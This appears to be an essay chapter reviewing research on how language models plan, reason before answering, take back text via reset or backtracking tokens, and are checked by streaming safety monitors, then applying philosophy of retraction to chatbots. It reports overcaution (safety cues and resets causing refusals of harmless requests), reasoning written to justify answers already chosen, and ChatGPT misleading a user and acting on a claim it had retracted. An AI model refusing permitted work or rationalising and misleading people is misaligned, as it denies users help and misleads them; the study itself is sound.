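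The effect of reasoning on safety may depend on model size. In tests of Qwen-3 models, *SafeRBench* (2025) found that reasoning made a very small model riskier and medium-sized ones safer. It also made the largest, with 235 billion parameters, riskier, because its unsafe answers became easier to act on. Larger models from other companies don't show the same pattern, at least in how often they refuse. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, with and without reasoning, and found that reasoning changed their refusal rates by at most 1.5 percentage points. It did change how Qwen3-32B refused. The model gave a bare refusal 8.9% of the time with reasoning and 18.3% without.

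Forethought includes deciding whether to answer, and reasoning can make that decision worse. *UtilityBench* (2026) tested four models on answerable questions mixed with questions they should decline. Reasoning made the models more accurate on the answerable questions, but also more likely to attempt the ones they should have declined. The extra errors sometimes cancelled out the benefit of the extra correct answers.

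Telling a model to think harder about safety can also make it refuse more harmless requests. When Ri and colleagues put a short safety reminder at the start of Olmo-3-7B-Think's reasoning, the share of harmful requests it answered fell from 70.6% to 30.7%, but the share of harmless requests it refused rose from 21.2% to 49.1%. A more general cue seems to have little effect. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) added "Let's think step by step" to prompts for models from four families and found only small, inconsistent changes in unnecessary refusals. The wording of the refusals in the training data mattered more.

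How well a method appears to work can depend on the test. *ThinkSafe* (2026) trains models on safety reasoning that they generate themselves. In the paper's own tests, this cut the average of Qwen3-8B's harmful-answer and over-refusal rates from 19.57% to 4.50%. Ri and colleagues tested the method on the same model with harder prompts. Harmful answers fell from 86.9% to 30.9%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 6.0% to 44.6%.

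### Tact

Huang, Zhao and Gao (2025), in *SI-Bench*, tested whether reasoning before replying helps language models with tact. They used 312 real conversations from a Chinese social networking app, each ending with an awkward message, such as a rejection, a hint or a challenge to the other person's sincerity. Eight models replied to each message twice, once directly and once after writing an analysis of the sender's motives and feelings and a strategy for responding. Three annotators then compared the two replies without knowing which was which.

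For all eight models, the direct reply won more often than the reply written after an analysis. The replies written after analysis won from 31.2% of comparisons for Claude 4 Sonnet to 48.6% for GPT-4o. The result was similar for a psychology graduate who wrote replies by hand: those written after analysis won 43.4%. In one case, a model's analysis recommended changing the topic, and its reply did so abruptly, while the direct reply moved gently from negotiating a phone call to keeping the other person company.

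These results don't show that forethought makes people or models tactless. The researchers prescribed the form of the analysis, and they think it interfered with the graduate's usual, more intuitive thinking. The average scores were also less one-sided than the comparisons, with three models, including GPT-4o, scoring higher after the analysis. The top score went to replies that took control of the conversation, which a tactful person might not want to do.

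Tact depends partly on understanding what other people think and feel, and reasoning doesn't reliably improve that either. In *PerSo* (2026), reasoning raised the largest Qwen-3.5 model's accuracy at identifying people's emotions from 41.0% to 48.75%, but slightly lowered its accuracy at identifying their beliefs, from 80.5% to 79.0%. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on three tests of inferring what others think. The reasoning models did better on one, worse on another, and had mixed results on the third.

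### Planning a rhyme

A model can also plan without writing anything down. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To find out whether it had planned the rhyme before writing the second line or looked for one only near the end, the researchers searched its internal activity for features, patterns that often correspond to recognisable concepts.

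Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written the second line. The "rabbit" features also made the word "like" more likely, because it could introduce a comparison with a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They could also plant a word that the model had not considered. The line "The silver moon casts its gentle light" originally led to "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" planted at the line break, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither ending rhymes with "light", but both lines make sense, so the model must have written towards the planted word rather than attaching it at the end.

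Across 25 randomly chosen poems, the line ended in the planted word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, planting a word had this effect only at the line break. The researchers found such plans in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their tools missed some of the features.

Later work suggests that other models often have the information needed for such a plan without using it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could detect the coming rhyme in the internal activity of models from three families, more clearly in larger models. But altering that activity showed that only Gemma-3-27B depended on it.

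Haiku's rhyming meets part of the definition of forethought, because the model chose a rhyme word and shaped the line around it before writing either. It had no draft to revise, even in inner speech. But the plan covered only one line, and the user had already decided that there should be a poem.

### Reasoning that defends a decision

People sometimes make a decision first and find reasons for it afterwards. Ri and colleagues found signs of something similar in reasoning models. They used a model's internal activity at the first token of its hidden reasoning to predict whether it would eventually refuse, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, where guessing would give 50%. The signal was weak through most of the request and rose sharply near its end.

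They then tested whether the rest of the reasoning could change the outcome. They kept the first part of a reasoning text, generated several answers from it and measured how often these were refusals. If $q$ is the share of refusals, then

$$4q(1-q)$$

is 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they all agree. With only the first fifth of the reasoning in place, the average was already below 0.2, about what a 95-to-5 split would give. The texts sometimes appeared to change direction, with an argument for refusing followed by one for helping. Between 71% and 92% of these changes had no significant effect on the answer.

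Other evidence suggests that models sometimes choose an answer before reasoning towards it. *What's the plan?* (2026) points out that models nudged by researchers towards a wrong answer often write reasoning that justifies it, so they must have had the answer before they wrote the justification. A reader commenting on *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* compares this to the couplet, with the answer as the rhyme and the reasoning steps as the line that leads to it.

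Forethought did take place in these cases, in the sense that the model settled on its answer before giving it. This happened in the model's internal activity, and the written reasoning contributed little to the decision, though it may have helped with the wording. An answer settled early can still be a bad one, as when the model adopts a user's wrong suggestion.

Some written reasoning comes early enough to affect the decision. A model can rightly refuse an obviously harmful request at once, but in OpenAI's cipher example the refusal seems to depend on letters that the model decoded one by one. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) also found that suppressing an internal signal that controls refusal in ordinary chat models worked less reliably in reasoning models, which suggests that their decision to refuse is less tied to a single point.

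### Reasoning that the user can see

Some chatbots display their reasoning while the user waits. The user can read and react to it, so it counts as delivered under the definition used here, however it is labeled. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people who saw a chatbot display emotionally supportive thoughts gave it an average empathy score of 55.6, compared with 45.8 from people who saw no thoughts.

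Displayed reasoning can also do harm that the answer avoids. In the cipher example, the hidden reasoning included the sentence "The user is effectively tricking me." The suspicion was fair there, but an innocent user who read it would see an accusation, even if the answer was friendly. OpenAI noted a related problem with o1. ChatGPT shows users a summary of the model's reasoning, where forbidden content could also appear. The company trained the summariser to leave such content out. In 0.06% of cases in a test with o1-preview, an earlier version, the summary contained forbidden content that the answer did not.

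A model can therefore use visible reasoning to think before it answers, but it can't review that reasoning before the user sees it. If the model writes a remark in its reasoning and then decides the remark would be hurtful, the user has already read it. With o1, OpenAI hides the full reasoning and shows the user only a summary and the answer.

### Speaking without time to reason

A voice assistant in a live conversation may have to start speaking almost immediately, which leaves little time for hidden reasoning. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* argues that a chat model without reasoning "has no opportunity to deliberate", because its first tokens are already part of the reply.

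That is true of written deliberation, but some forethought is still possible. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose its rhyme without writing any hidden text, and the signal that Ri and colleagues used to predict refusals appeared before the first token of reasoning. A spoken reply could also begin with its direction already settled, and training on revised answers could make a good direction more likely. But a model can't work through a problem that needs written steps, such as a long cipher, before it starts speaking. If it finds an error after that, it can only correct itself aloud.

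## Taking text back partway through a reply

A model can also learn to restart a reply that has begun badly. It can't erase its own text, so it outputs a backtracking token, a special symbol that causes the program running the model to delete some or all of the text so far.

### Discarding the whole draft

Zhang and colleagues trained models to take back harmful replies partway through. When the model detects that its reply has become unsafe, it generates a reset token and then a new reply. Once generation is complete, the program deletes everything up to and including the reset token and returns the rest. Until then, the rejected draft stays in the model's input and may help it write a safer reply.

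The training has two stages. The first uses prompts that each have a safe reply and an unsafe one. The researchers cut the unsafe reply off at random points until a safety classifier judged the remaining opening to be unsafe. They wanted the model to stop early, but not before there was any sign of trouble. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y^+$ the safe reply, $u$ the unsafe opening and $r$ the reset token, with $\oplus$ joining pieces of text. The training minimises

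$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(r \oplus y^+ \mid x \oplus u)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)\big].$$

The first term makes the model more likely to reset and write the safe reply after an unsafe opening. The second is ordinary training on safe replies that directly follow the prompt. The unsafe opening $u$ appears only to the right of the bar, as given text, so the training doesn't directly make it more probable. If $u$ were on the left with $r$ and $y^+$, the model would also learn to write an unsafe opening as the first step towards a good reply.

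After this stage the models knew how to reset but hardly ever did so. Llama 3 8B reset in 0.2% of its replies to the safety prompts, and Gemma 2 2B in 2.4%. The second stage used direct preference optimisation, a method that takes pairs of replies and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. There were two kinds of pair:

- An unsafe opening followed by a reset and a safe reply ($u \oplus r \oplus y^+$) is better than the full unsafe reply ($y^-$).
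- A safe reply ($y^+$) is better than the opening of that reply followed by a reset and an unsafe reply.

Zhang and colleagues then tested the models on 1,033 prompts from four collections of safety tests and compared the results with those of models trained on the same data without resets.

| | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies, ordinary training | 5.2% | 10.8% |
| Unsafe replies, backtracking | 1.5% | 6.1% |
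| Replies in which the backtracking model reset | 49.9% | 60.6% |
| Unsafe replies with random sampling, ordinary training | 14.4% | 25.2% |
| Unsafe replies with random sampling, backtracking | 2.8% | 7.6% |

In the first three rows, the models always chose the most probable token. In the last two, they picked tokens at random, weighted by probability, as chatbots usually do, and the advantage of backtracking grew. The backtracking model, answering once, still gave fewer unsafe replies than the ordinary model did when it answered twice and the safer answer was kept. On a general test of helpfulness, Llama's score rose from 6.68 to 7.12 and Gemma's fell from 5.20 to 4.96.

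With Llama, resets delayed the first word of the final reply by about a second on average and reduced useful tokens per second by about 12%. These figures come from prompts likely to trigger resets. In tests unrelated to safety, the models almost never reset. Slightly lowering the reset token's score during generation removed most of the delay and left safety about the same, which suggests that many resets were unnecessary. Lowering the score a lot doubled the rate of unsafe replies.

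The method was designed for unsafe text, which is often easy to recognise. Zhang and colleagues expect invented facts and faulty reasoning to be harder for a model to spot, as the experiments on self-correction also suggest. Backtracking also gave better, though incomplete, protection against deliberate attempts to get round safety training.

### The same token, seen or unseen

The program discards text only when the reply is finished, so the method requires holding back the output. A reset can come at any point before the last token, so even the first word may be discarded. The user therefore has to wait for the whole reply, and the extra second is only part of that wait.

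In one of Zhang and colleagues' illustrations, the model begins "Here is a vile letter", resets, and then declines to help. If the output is held back, the user sees only a polite refusal. If it is streamed, the user also learns that the model was about to write the letter, just as a court that hears "thuh" before "officer" can guess that the speaker was about to say "cop". Streaming therefore turns a silent repair into a visible retraction, like the replies that vanish from the screen in some deployed chatbots.

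How much the reader sees depends on how early the model resets. When a user asked for a manifesto urging workers to violence, the backtracking version of Llama wrote only "Sure," before resetting. It then asked the user to explain what they wanted in non-violent terms. Nothing in "Sure," is harmful, so the model must have been responding mainly to the request, and here it could have made the same judgement before writing anything. The argument that harm is easier to recognise once part of the answer exists doesn't explain a reset this early.

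### Does the training favour a clean start?

Someone reading streamed text is better off if the model starts with the safe reply than if it starts with an unsafe one and then recovers. The second term of the first training stage encourages this by making $y^+$ more probable directly after the prompt. But neither kind of preference pair compares a reply that is safe from the start with one that recovers.

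The arithmetic shows how little the pairs say about openings. Split the unsafe reply $y^-$ into its opening $u$ and the remainder $v$. Preference optimisation depends on the difference between the log-probabilities of the two replies, measured against the same difference in the model before this stage. For the first kind of pair, the difference is

$$\log p(u \oplus r \oplus y^+ \mid x) - \log p(u \oplus v \mid x) = \log p(r \oplus y^+ \mid x, u) - \log p(v \mid x, u).$$

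Both replies begin with $u$, so its probability cancels. The pair trains the model to reset after an unsafe opening, but does not directly train it to avoid that opening. In the second kind of pair, both replies begin with the same safe text, which cancels in the same way. Training can still change the opening indirectly, since the same parameters produce all the tokens. Directly favouring a clean start would have required a third kind of pair, in which $y^+$ is preferred to $u \oplus r \oplus y^+$.

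The pairs also do little to discourage needless resets, because they penalise a reset from a safe opening only when an unsafe reply follows. Zhang and colleagues say they could have added pairs in which both the original reply and the one after the reset are safe, but they didn't, for simplicity.

This may explain why the reset rates are so high. Ordinary Llama gave unsafe replies to only 5.2% of the prompts, yet the backtracking version reset on 49.9%. So on at least 44.7% of the prompts, the backtracking version reset even though ordinary Llama had answered safely. Some of these resets were false alarms, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. In other cases, the backtracking version may have started an unsafe reply where ordinary Llama would not have. The reset rates alone don't show how common each was.

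A similar token for mathematics had a different effect. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems.

In each step of a solution, the model names a quantity and then calculates it. The typical error is to name a quantity that can't be calculated yet. The researchers inserted such errors into the training solutions, each followed by a token meaning "go back". On the hardest problems in one set, accuracy rose from 78% to 94% when each step had a 50% chance of an inserted error.

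Despite the errors in their training data, the models seldom made and withdrew errors themselves. When the chance of an inserted error was one in five, they went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. At each step, four in five training examples still went straight to a correct quantity, so a correct quantity remained the most probable thing to write. When the chance was one in two, the average rose to between two and four. A model can therefore learn to prefer going straight to a correct quantity without any explicit ranking, provided that enough of its training examples do so.

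In the same experiments, detecting an error and trying again helped far less than training on errors and their corrections. Just after a model named a wrong quantity, its internal activity indicated the mistake about 60% of the time, even if its training had included only correct solutions. But when the researchers used this signal to send the model back to try again, accuracy on the hard problems rose only from 78% to 80%.

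*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) offers a loose parallel from robotics. It compared robots that learned from corrections made after an error with robots that learned from corrections made just before one. The robots that learned from corrections after an error made more needless recovery movements, even in attempts that succeeded.

### Replacing only the faulty passage

Starting again is wasteful when most of the reply is good. Sel, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BSAFE*, give the example of a model that writes pages of useful code and one offensive comment. Their method keeps the code and replaces the comment, in four steps:

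1. The model writes a token that marks the start of a correction and identifies the kind of fault, such as toxicity or bias.
2. It repeats the faulty passage exactly, which identifies the words to remove.
3. It writes a second token, followed by a replacement.
4. It continues the reply from there.

In one of the prompts used to generate training data, an answer about what makes a good leader changes "He is smart and confident" to "They are smart and confident". A reset would have discarded the whole answer to change one pronoun.

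Sel and colleagues had Gemma 2 27B generate 128,000 questions, along with answers that went wrong somewhere and corrections to them. As in Zhang and colleagues' method, the model doesn't learn to produce the original faulty passage. It learns to repeat the passage after the first token, but only as part of a correction. Because each kind of fault has its own token, a developer can make one kind of correction rarer without affecting the others. A medical researcher, for example, might not want the model to withdraw medical information.

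In a test of 100 replies that turned harmful partway through, an ordinary version of Gemma 2 9B continued harmfully in 52%. A version that used another team's resetting method did so in 45%, and the BSAFE version did so in 9%. Scores on two mathematics tests barely changed. But the training and test examples had a similar design, which probably favoured BSAFE.

Mathematics scores were also an incomplete measure of quality. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained on BSAFE's data won only 28.2% of comparisons with a standard model on ordinary chat requests. They blamed the generated answers in that data, which tended to be generic. For their new method, they took good answers from the model they were training and inserted faulty passages into them, so the correct continuation was the rest of the original answer. A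 model trained this way won 49.4% of comparisons, almost as many as the standard model.

The new method also drops the repetition. The model outputs the kind of fault and the number of tokens to remove. This took about 73 fewer tokens per correction than BSAFE, saving roughly 2.5 to 3.5 seconds on a typical server.

After training on 300,000 such examples, the model practised on its own replies. Another language model, acting as a critic, looked for faults, and each reply earned a reward:

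| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrote a safe reply without backtracking | +1.0 |
| Removed a real fault and continued well | +1.0 |
| Removed a real fault but continued badly | −0.2 |
| Removed text that had no fault | −0.5 |
| Left a fault in the reply | −1.0 |

Unlike the preference pairs, this scheme penalises a needless correction even when the next version is safe. But a clean reply and a successful recovery earn the same reward. The only reason to start well is that a recovery might fail. Suppose that a model which has written a fault removes it with probability $d$ and then continues well with probability $f$. Its expected reward is

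$$d\,\big[f - 0.2(1-f)\big] - (1-d).$$

If both probabilities are 0.9, this comes to about 0.69, compared with 1 for a clean reply. If both are 0.99, it comes to about 0.97, so a model gains less from starting well as it gets better at recovering.

On a set of harmful requests, the finished models gave harmful answers 1% to 2% of the time, compared with 24% to 28% for standard models and 14% to 17% for models that had only the first stage of training. When the researchers blocked the backtracking tokens in one finished model, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1% to 18%, still below the standard model's 24%. Most of the improvement therefore came from taking text back rather than from writing safer first drafts. The 18% may overstate how often the model begins badly, because blocking the tokens forces it to continue where it would normally have stopped.

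### How long a buffer has to be

Removing a counted number of tokens can work with streaming if the program holds the newest text in a small buffer before showing it. If the buffer holds $B$ tokens and the model withdraws the last $X$, the reader never sees them as long as $X \le B$. Otherwise, $X - B$ tokens vanish from the screen. At 50 tokens a second, a buffer of 25 tokens delays the text by half a second.

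The buffer may need to be fairly large, although Sel and colleagues say that a small one allows nearly real-time correction. Many of the 73 tokens saved per correction must have been in the faulty passage, which BSAFE would have repeated, so a typical passage was probably dozens of tokens long. A buffer of a few words would hide the change from "he" to "they" but would be too small to hide the removal of a paragraph.

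People have almost no such buffer, and in the tongue-twister experiments they often stopped a fifth of a second too late. A developer can give a model that much time, or several seconds, by delaying when the program shows the text.

### Checking the stream from outside

A check at the end of a reply comes too late for streamed text, as *PGuard* (2026) points out. Several teams have therefore built checkers, separate from the model writing the reply, that read the text as it appears and can decide to stop it.

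The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that labels every token as safe, unsafe or controversial. To avoid stopping a reply because of one mislabeled token, it flags the reply only after labeling two tokens in a row unsafe or controversial. To find where a training example became unsafe, the researchers had several models continue the text from each token. They marked a token as the turning point if at least 85% of the continuations were judged harmful or controversial and another model also classified the text up to that token as unsafe.

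In about 86% of 813 test replies, the checker's first flag fell in the sentence that people had marked as the first unsafe or controversial one. Reasoning text was harder, with about 67% of cases caught within the first 128 tokens. On average, the checker scored about two points lower than a version that reads the whole reply, which is a small drop given that it can stop early.

A checker that reads one token at a time has to judge unfinished sentences. According to *FreoStream* (2026), this causes such checkers to block harmless text on sensitive subjects and miss some harmful text. One remedy is to wait for a more complete unit of text. *C-SafeGen* (2026) checks at the end of each claim and can go back and generate the claim again. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks at the end of each sentence. The checker reads each sentence while the model writes the next one into a hidden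 buffer, and the program shows the checked sentence only if it passes.

Across five tests, SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones. Its advantage over token-by-token checking varied. On one test, SentGuard caught 88.7% within two sentences, while the streaming version of Qwen3Guard caught 52.8%, with similar rates of false alarms. On another, the figures were 83.5% and 76.6%. The two checkers were also trained differently, so where they check doesn't explain the whole gap.

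Even a false-alarm rate of 7.41% matters, for the same reason that needless revisions do. Suppose 100 of 10,000 replies are unsafe. At these rates the checker would catch about 90 of them within two sentences, but it would also flag about 730 of the 9,900 safe ones, or about eight false alarms for every unsafe reply caught. Ordinary conversation would probably set off fewer false alarms, because some of the tests deliberately include harmless text that looks harmful.

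Another remedy is to predict harmful text before it appears. The checker in *Predict, Don't React* (2026) estimates whether the likely continuations of a reply will be harmful. It stepped in on time more often than a comparable checker that looks for the point where a reply becomes unsafe. This method is closer to thinking before speaking, because it assesses words the model hasn't written yet.

### Models that rewrite earlier words

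Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several rounds, many at a time, instead of writing from left to right. *Beyond Replacement* (2026) explains that a standard diffusion model can't change a word once it has filled it in. Ordinary left-to-right models have the same limitation.

*LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction. In each round, the model fills a blank if its confidence in the best candidate exceeds one threshold, and overwrites an existing token if its confidence in a different token exceeds a second threshold. It learned to overwrite tokens by restoring texts in which some had been replaced at random.

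The thresholds let a developer choose how much the model relies on revision rather than a careful first draft. In its fast mode, the model fills blanks at lower confidence and relies on overwriting to fix mistakes. In this mode, the version with 100 billion parameters produced 5.93 tokens per round and scored an average of 72.34 across the tests. Its predecessor, which couldn't overwrite tokens, produced 3.08 and scored 72.43. The new model was thus almost twice as fast, with about the same average score. However, it had also had extra training, and it scored lower on some tests, including a programming test where the score fell from 41.58 to 37.11. A more careful mode raised the average to 73.54 at 3.64 tokens per round.

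Overwriting one token with another can't easily fix a sentence that needs an extra word, so *Beyond Replacement* adds insertion and deletion, which helped most when the draft contained many errors. Diffusion models can also rewrite for safety. In *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a detector checks the first block of text, and if it looks unsafe, the program turns words back into blanks for the model to fill again. This also removes the rejected words from the model's input, whereas a reset token leaves them there.

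LLaDA2.1 normally makes its changes within a block of text before finalising it, so a program can hide them by showing only finished blocks. An optional setting lets the model revise earlier blocks based on later ones, which improved its scores but made it somewhat slower. If the program has already shown those earlier blocks, the reader will see the words change.

### Stopping in the middle of a sentence

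People usually stop soon after they notice trouble, even in the middle of a word, as the main interruption rule predicts. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes a case in which Claude detected that it should refuse but finished a grammatical sentence before doing so. Training on backtracking tokens can weaken this tendency to finish the sentence first, by giving the model practice at abandoning sentences that would otherwise have continued smoothly. Llama's reset after "Sure," came well before the end of a sentence.

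Stopping late only wastes computing time if the output is held back, but if it is streamed, the reader receives the rest of the faulty sentence unless the buffer is at least a sentence long. A buffer like SentGuard's would hide a fault that the model withdraws at the end of the same sentence, but not one it notices two sentences later.

Levelt suggested that a speaker who cuts a word short may also be signalling that the word was wrong. But a reader who sees a sentence vanish from the screen can't tell whether it was false, forbidden or just badly phrased.

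## What a correction cancels and what it leaves behind

Saying "I take that back" is clearer than making a sentence vanish from the screen, because it tells the listener that the speaker no longer stands by the words. But the third premise of the argument for substitution also requires the correction to cancel what the faulty version did. A false statement does at least two things. It commits the speaker to defending it, and it gives the listener something to believe. A correction can end the speaker's commitment without removing the listener's belief.

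### Three ways to undo an utterance

People make promises, give orders and concede elections by speaking, and philosophers call these speech acts. In *Actually, Scratch That!*, Caponetto describes someone who tells a friend in trouble, "I will help you." Following the philosopher J. L. Austin, she separates three things the speaker does: saying something meaningful, making a promise and making the friend feel relieved. The promise obliges the speaker to help and entitles the friend to complain if no help comes. The relief is a causal effect, which the friend may or may not feel. Assertions also create obligations, because they commit the speaker to having reasons for the claim and entitle listeners to ask for those reasons or to repeat the claim on the speaker's authority.

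Caponetto distinguishes three ways in which people undo speech acts.

An annulment declares that an act never took effect, although people thought it had. If the priest who conducted a wedding turns out to have been fake, an annulment establishes that the couple were never married.

A retraction ends an act's effects after they have begun. In November 2000 Al Gore conceded the US presidential election to George W. Bush, then retracted the concession as the count in Florida tightened.

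An amendment adjusts the act without withdrawing it. A witness at O. J. Simpson's trial said that a woman "clung on to me", and a moment later changed this to "Well, she collapsed on me." The witness was still testifying, but to something slightly different. Hannah's change from "paintings" to "frames" was also an amendment, and so are many everyday repairs.

Caponetto calls retraction "retrospective" but not "retroactive". A retraction ends an obligation from that moment on, but can't change the fact that the obligation existed. It also doesn't undo what the remark caused. If a remark made someone angry, the speaker who withdraws it no longer has to defend it, but the anger may last. ChatGPT could withdraw its claim about the woman at the beach, but Small had already driven there.

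The audience also has to recognise the retraction. A person who has promised to meet a friend at the airport can't cancel the promise by announcing a change of mind while alone. And the original act must still have effects to end, so nobody can retract an order that someone has already carried out.

People sometimes disown their words without retracting them. In 2014 the *Irish Times* quoted Donald Trump comparing Scottish wind farms to the Lockerbie bombing, and he replied on Twitter that he "never said it". Caponetto calls this a denial rather than a retraction, because a speaker who retracts a statement admits to having made it. ChatGPT's apology at the beach fell between the two, because it began with an "if" that left open whether ChatGPT had led Small to expect a real meeting.

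### Whether a retraction restores what came before

Kukla, in *The Ethics of Retraction*, objects to Caponetto's earlier idea that a successful retraction restores the situation that preceded the original act. Someone who retracts a warning has still warned the listener. Withdrawing a marriage proposal doesn't return a couple to where they were before it, because friends may have changed their plans and there may be wedding guests to disinvite. Kukla thinks a retraction removes the main obligation the original act created but often leaves others in place, and compares it to kintsugi, the Japanese art of mending broken pottery with precious metal so that the cracks still show.

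The two philosophers disagree less than this suggests. In her newer chapter, Caponetto accepts that the original act stays on the record, though she still maintains that a retraction resets its effects. Their remaining dispute is partly about how to classify what a retraction leaves behind, such as the awkward position of a guest whose host has withdrawn an invitation. The guest has to deal with the awkwardness whether or not it counts as an effect of the invitation.

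They also disagree about speakers who retract a statement and then behave as if it still stood. Kukla and Dan Steinberg imagine a technology executive who says that women don't make good programmers, takes it back under pressure, and goes on hiring only men. They think the retraction fails. Caponetto thinks it succeeds, because the executive would no longer be obliged to give evidence for the original claim if a reporter later demanded it. In her view, the hiring casts doubt on the executive's stated reason for retracting, that it had been wrong to generalise. Retractions often come with a reason, and that reason is a new assertion that can be false.

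ChatGPT did much the same as the executive. Soon after apologizing, it told Small that the soulmate wasn't ready yet, which makes sense only if there is a soulmate. By Kukla's standard, the retraction failed. Caponetto's standard is more lenient, but a retraction that met it would only free ChatGPT from having to defend its first story, and Small still went to the second meeting.

Sometimes the listener won't let the speaker retract. *Nevermind* (Bussière-Caraes, Incurvati and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Shannon, who bets Raymond sixpence that it will rain tomorrow. He accepts. She then glances at the forecast and tries to take the bet back, but he says, "Too late." In another, an employee resigns in a rage, and the employer points out that this saves the company severance pay. The employee tries to withdraw the resignation, but the employer refuses.

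Less powerful people can refuse a retraction too. A parent promises a daughter a pony, finds out what ponies cost and takes the promise back. "You can't, you promised!" she says. Bussière-Caraes and colleagues argue that this reply would make no sense if the parent's words had already ended the promise. They conclude that a retraction is a proposal to undo something, and that listeners can accept or reject the proposal. The daughter can't make her parent buy a pony, but she can keep treating the promise as binding and later say, correctly, that her parent broke it.

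Their most difficult case is a general who cancels an order to attack at dawn. The cancellation releases her soldiers from the order whether or not they agree to it. Bussière-Caraes and colleagues reply that the general's rank also lets her give the order without anyone's agreement, so the case reflects how armies work rather than anything special about retraction.

Kukla thinks this account makes retraction too difficult. A speaker can usually withdraw an unanswered question just by saying so, and if retractions were only proposals, nobody who said "I retract that" would be retracting anything by saying it. On Caponetto's intermediate view, listeners always have to recognise a retraction, but they have to accept it only in certain cases, such as a contract that the parties can end only by agreement.

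Her position fits the examples best. The bettor, the employee and the parent were all trying to escape an obligation to someone who was counting on it. A speaker who withdraws a factual claim usually takes less away from the listener. But Kukla notes exceptions, such as confessions, which people are slow to let anyone take back even though false ones are common.

A retraction can also be the wrong response. Kukla considers someone whose terrible advice has already led to harm. "Never mind, I take back that advice" would be inadequate, because it drops responsibility for the advice just when the adviser should accept it. An apology and some help would be better. The same objection applies to a chatbot that merely replaces its advice after a user has already acted on it.

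### Keeping score in a conversation

Commitments accumulate as people talk, and later remarks depend on earlier ones. The philosopher David Lewis compared this to the score in a baseball game. The conversational score is an informal record of what the participants take for granted and expect of one another, and it determines which remarks are appropriate next.

The rules of conversation are much more flexible than those of baseball. Simpson (2013), in *Un-ringing the Bell*, points out that a batter can't walk to first base after three balls, because the rules require four. But if someone interrupts a discussion of Scottish independence to say how much she loves soft cheese, and nobody objects, cheese becomes a proper topic.

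Bussière-Caraes and colleagues use this idea to work out what a retraction should remove. Let $C$ be the set of possible situations that the participants haven't yet ruled out. Shannon says that it is raining, which rules out every situation in which it isn't. If $R$ is the set of situations in which it is raining, $C \cap R$ remains. Albert fetches an umbrella and remarks that it is blue, leaving

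$$C \cap R \cap B,$$

where $B$ is the set of situations in which the umbrella is blue. Shannon then looks out of the window and says that she was wrong about the rain.

If the retraction simply took them back to $C$, they would also lose the colour of the umbrella, which has nothing to do with the weather. Bussière-Caraes and colleagues propose that the participants go back to the point before Shannon's mistake and then replay everything said since, except the mistake. This gives

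$$C \cap B.$$

Replaying also removes conclusions that depended on the mistake. Suppose Shannon has planned a family trip after John told her it would rain, and John then takes this back. After the replay, she keeps her decisions about where to stop for petrol and what food to bring, but drops her decision to avoid the beach, because the rain was the only reason for it. Such revisions can take some effort. Bussière-Caraes and colleagues count this effort in favour of their model, since people find retractions disruptive, and more so when a lot depends on the original claim.

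A chatbot keeps its conversation history but doesn't replay it. Once it has apologized, the model may identify which remarks since the mistake no longer hold, but the text-generation procedure doesn't require it to. Resetting the conversation, as Anthropic advises after an interrupted reply, is like going back to $C$ because it removes the blue umbrella along with the mistake.

The score is also easier to change in some directions than in others. In one of Lewis's examples, as Simpson tells it, a woman says she is certain that she owns fewer than fifty pairs of socks, and someone asks whether she is really certain. From then on, any ordinary use of "certain" sounds careless. Returning to the relaxed standard is much harder, even though that standard was useful.

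The philosopher Mary Kate McGowan finds a similar asymmetry in sexist talk. One man's crude boast to a workmate about a woman can make it acceptable, there and then, to talk about women that way, even if the workmate just lets the remark pass. Undoing that effect by objecting afterwards is harder, and McGowan compares it to trying to "unring a bell".

Simpson accepts the asymmetry and explains it by arguing that words can draw people's attention to an idea instantly but can't draw it away as quickly. He imagines a celebrity blogger who wrongly reports that a pop singer is transsexual. Others quickly discredit the report, so nobody still has reason to believe it. Yet people continue to connect the singer with the rumour, partly because every denial mentions both. The connection fades only when people change the subject or enough time passes.

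The evidence for this explanation was incomplete. Simpson cited experiments in which a single slur lowered people's opinion of a member of the group it insulted, which shows how easy it is to bring an association to mind. But he knew of no study that compared this with how hard the association is to remove.

If he is right, the asymmetry especially affects tactful corrections. Suppose a chatbot suggests that a user's colleague may be jealous of her, then says it had no basis for this. The user no longer has any reason to believe the suggestion, but she may think of it the next time the colleague is curt. The correction also has to repeat the idea, which a better first reply would never have raised.

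### Who can take back a chatbot's statement

Caponetto argues that people can retract only their own speech acts. A parent who says "He takes it back" after a child's rude remark is really inviting the child to retract it. Organisations only appear to be an exception. Amnesty International gave Aung San Suu Kyi its Ambassador of Conscience award in 2009 and withdrew it in 2018, in a letter signed by Kumi Naidoo, who was not in office when she received it. Caponetto argues that Amnesty spoke both times, through different people.

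She doesn't discuss AI, but her examples suggest several ways to think about a chatbot. For instance, it might be a spokesperson, whose statements to customers are the company's own. The company could then retract them through a human employee, as Amnesty did through Naidoo. Because retracting a statement means admitting to having made it, the company would also accept responsibility for what the chatbot said.

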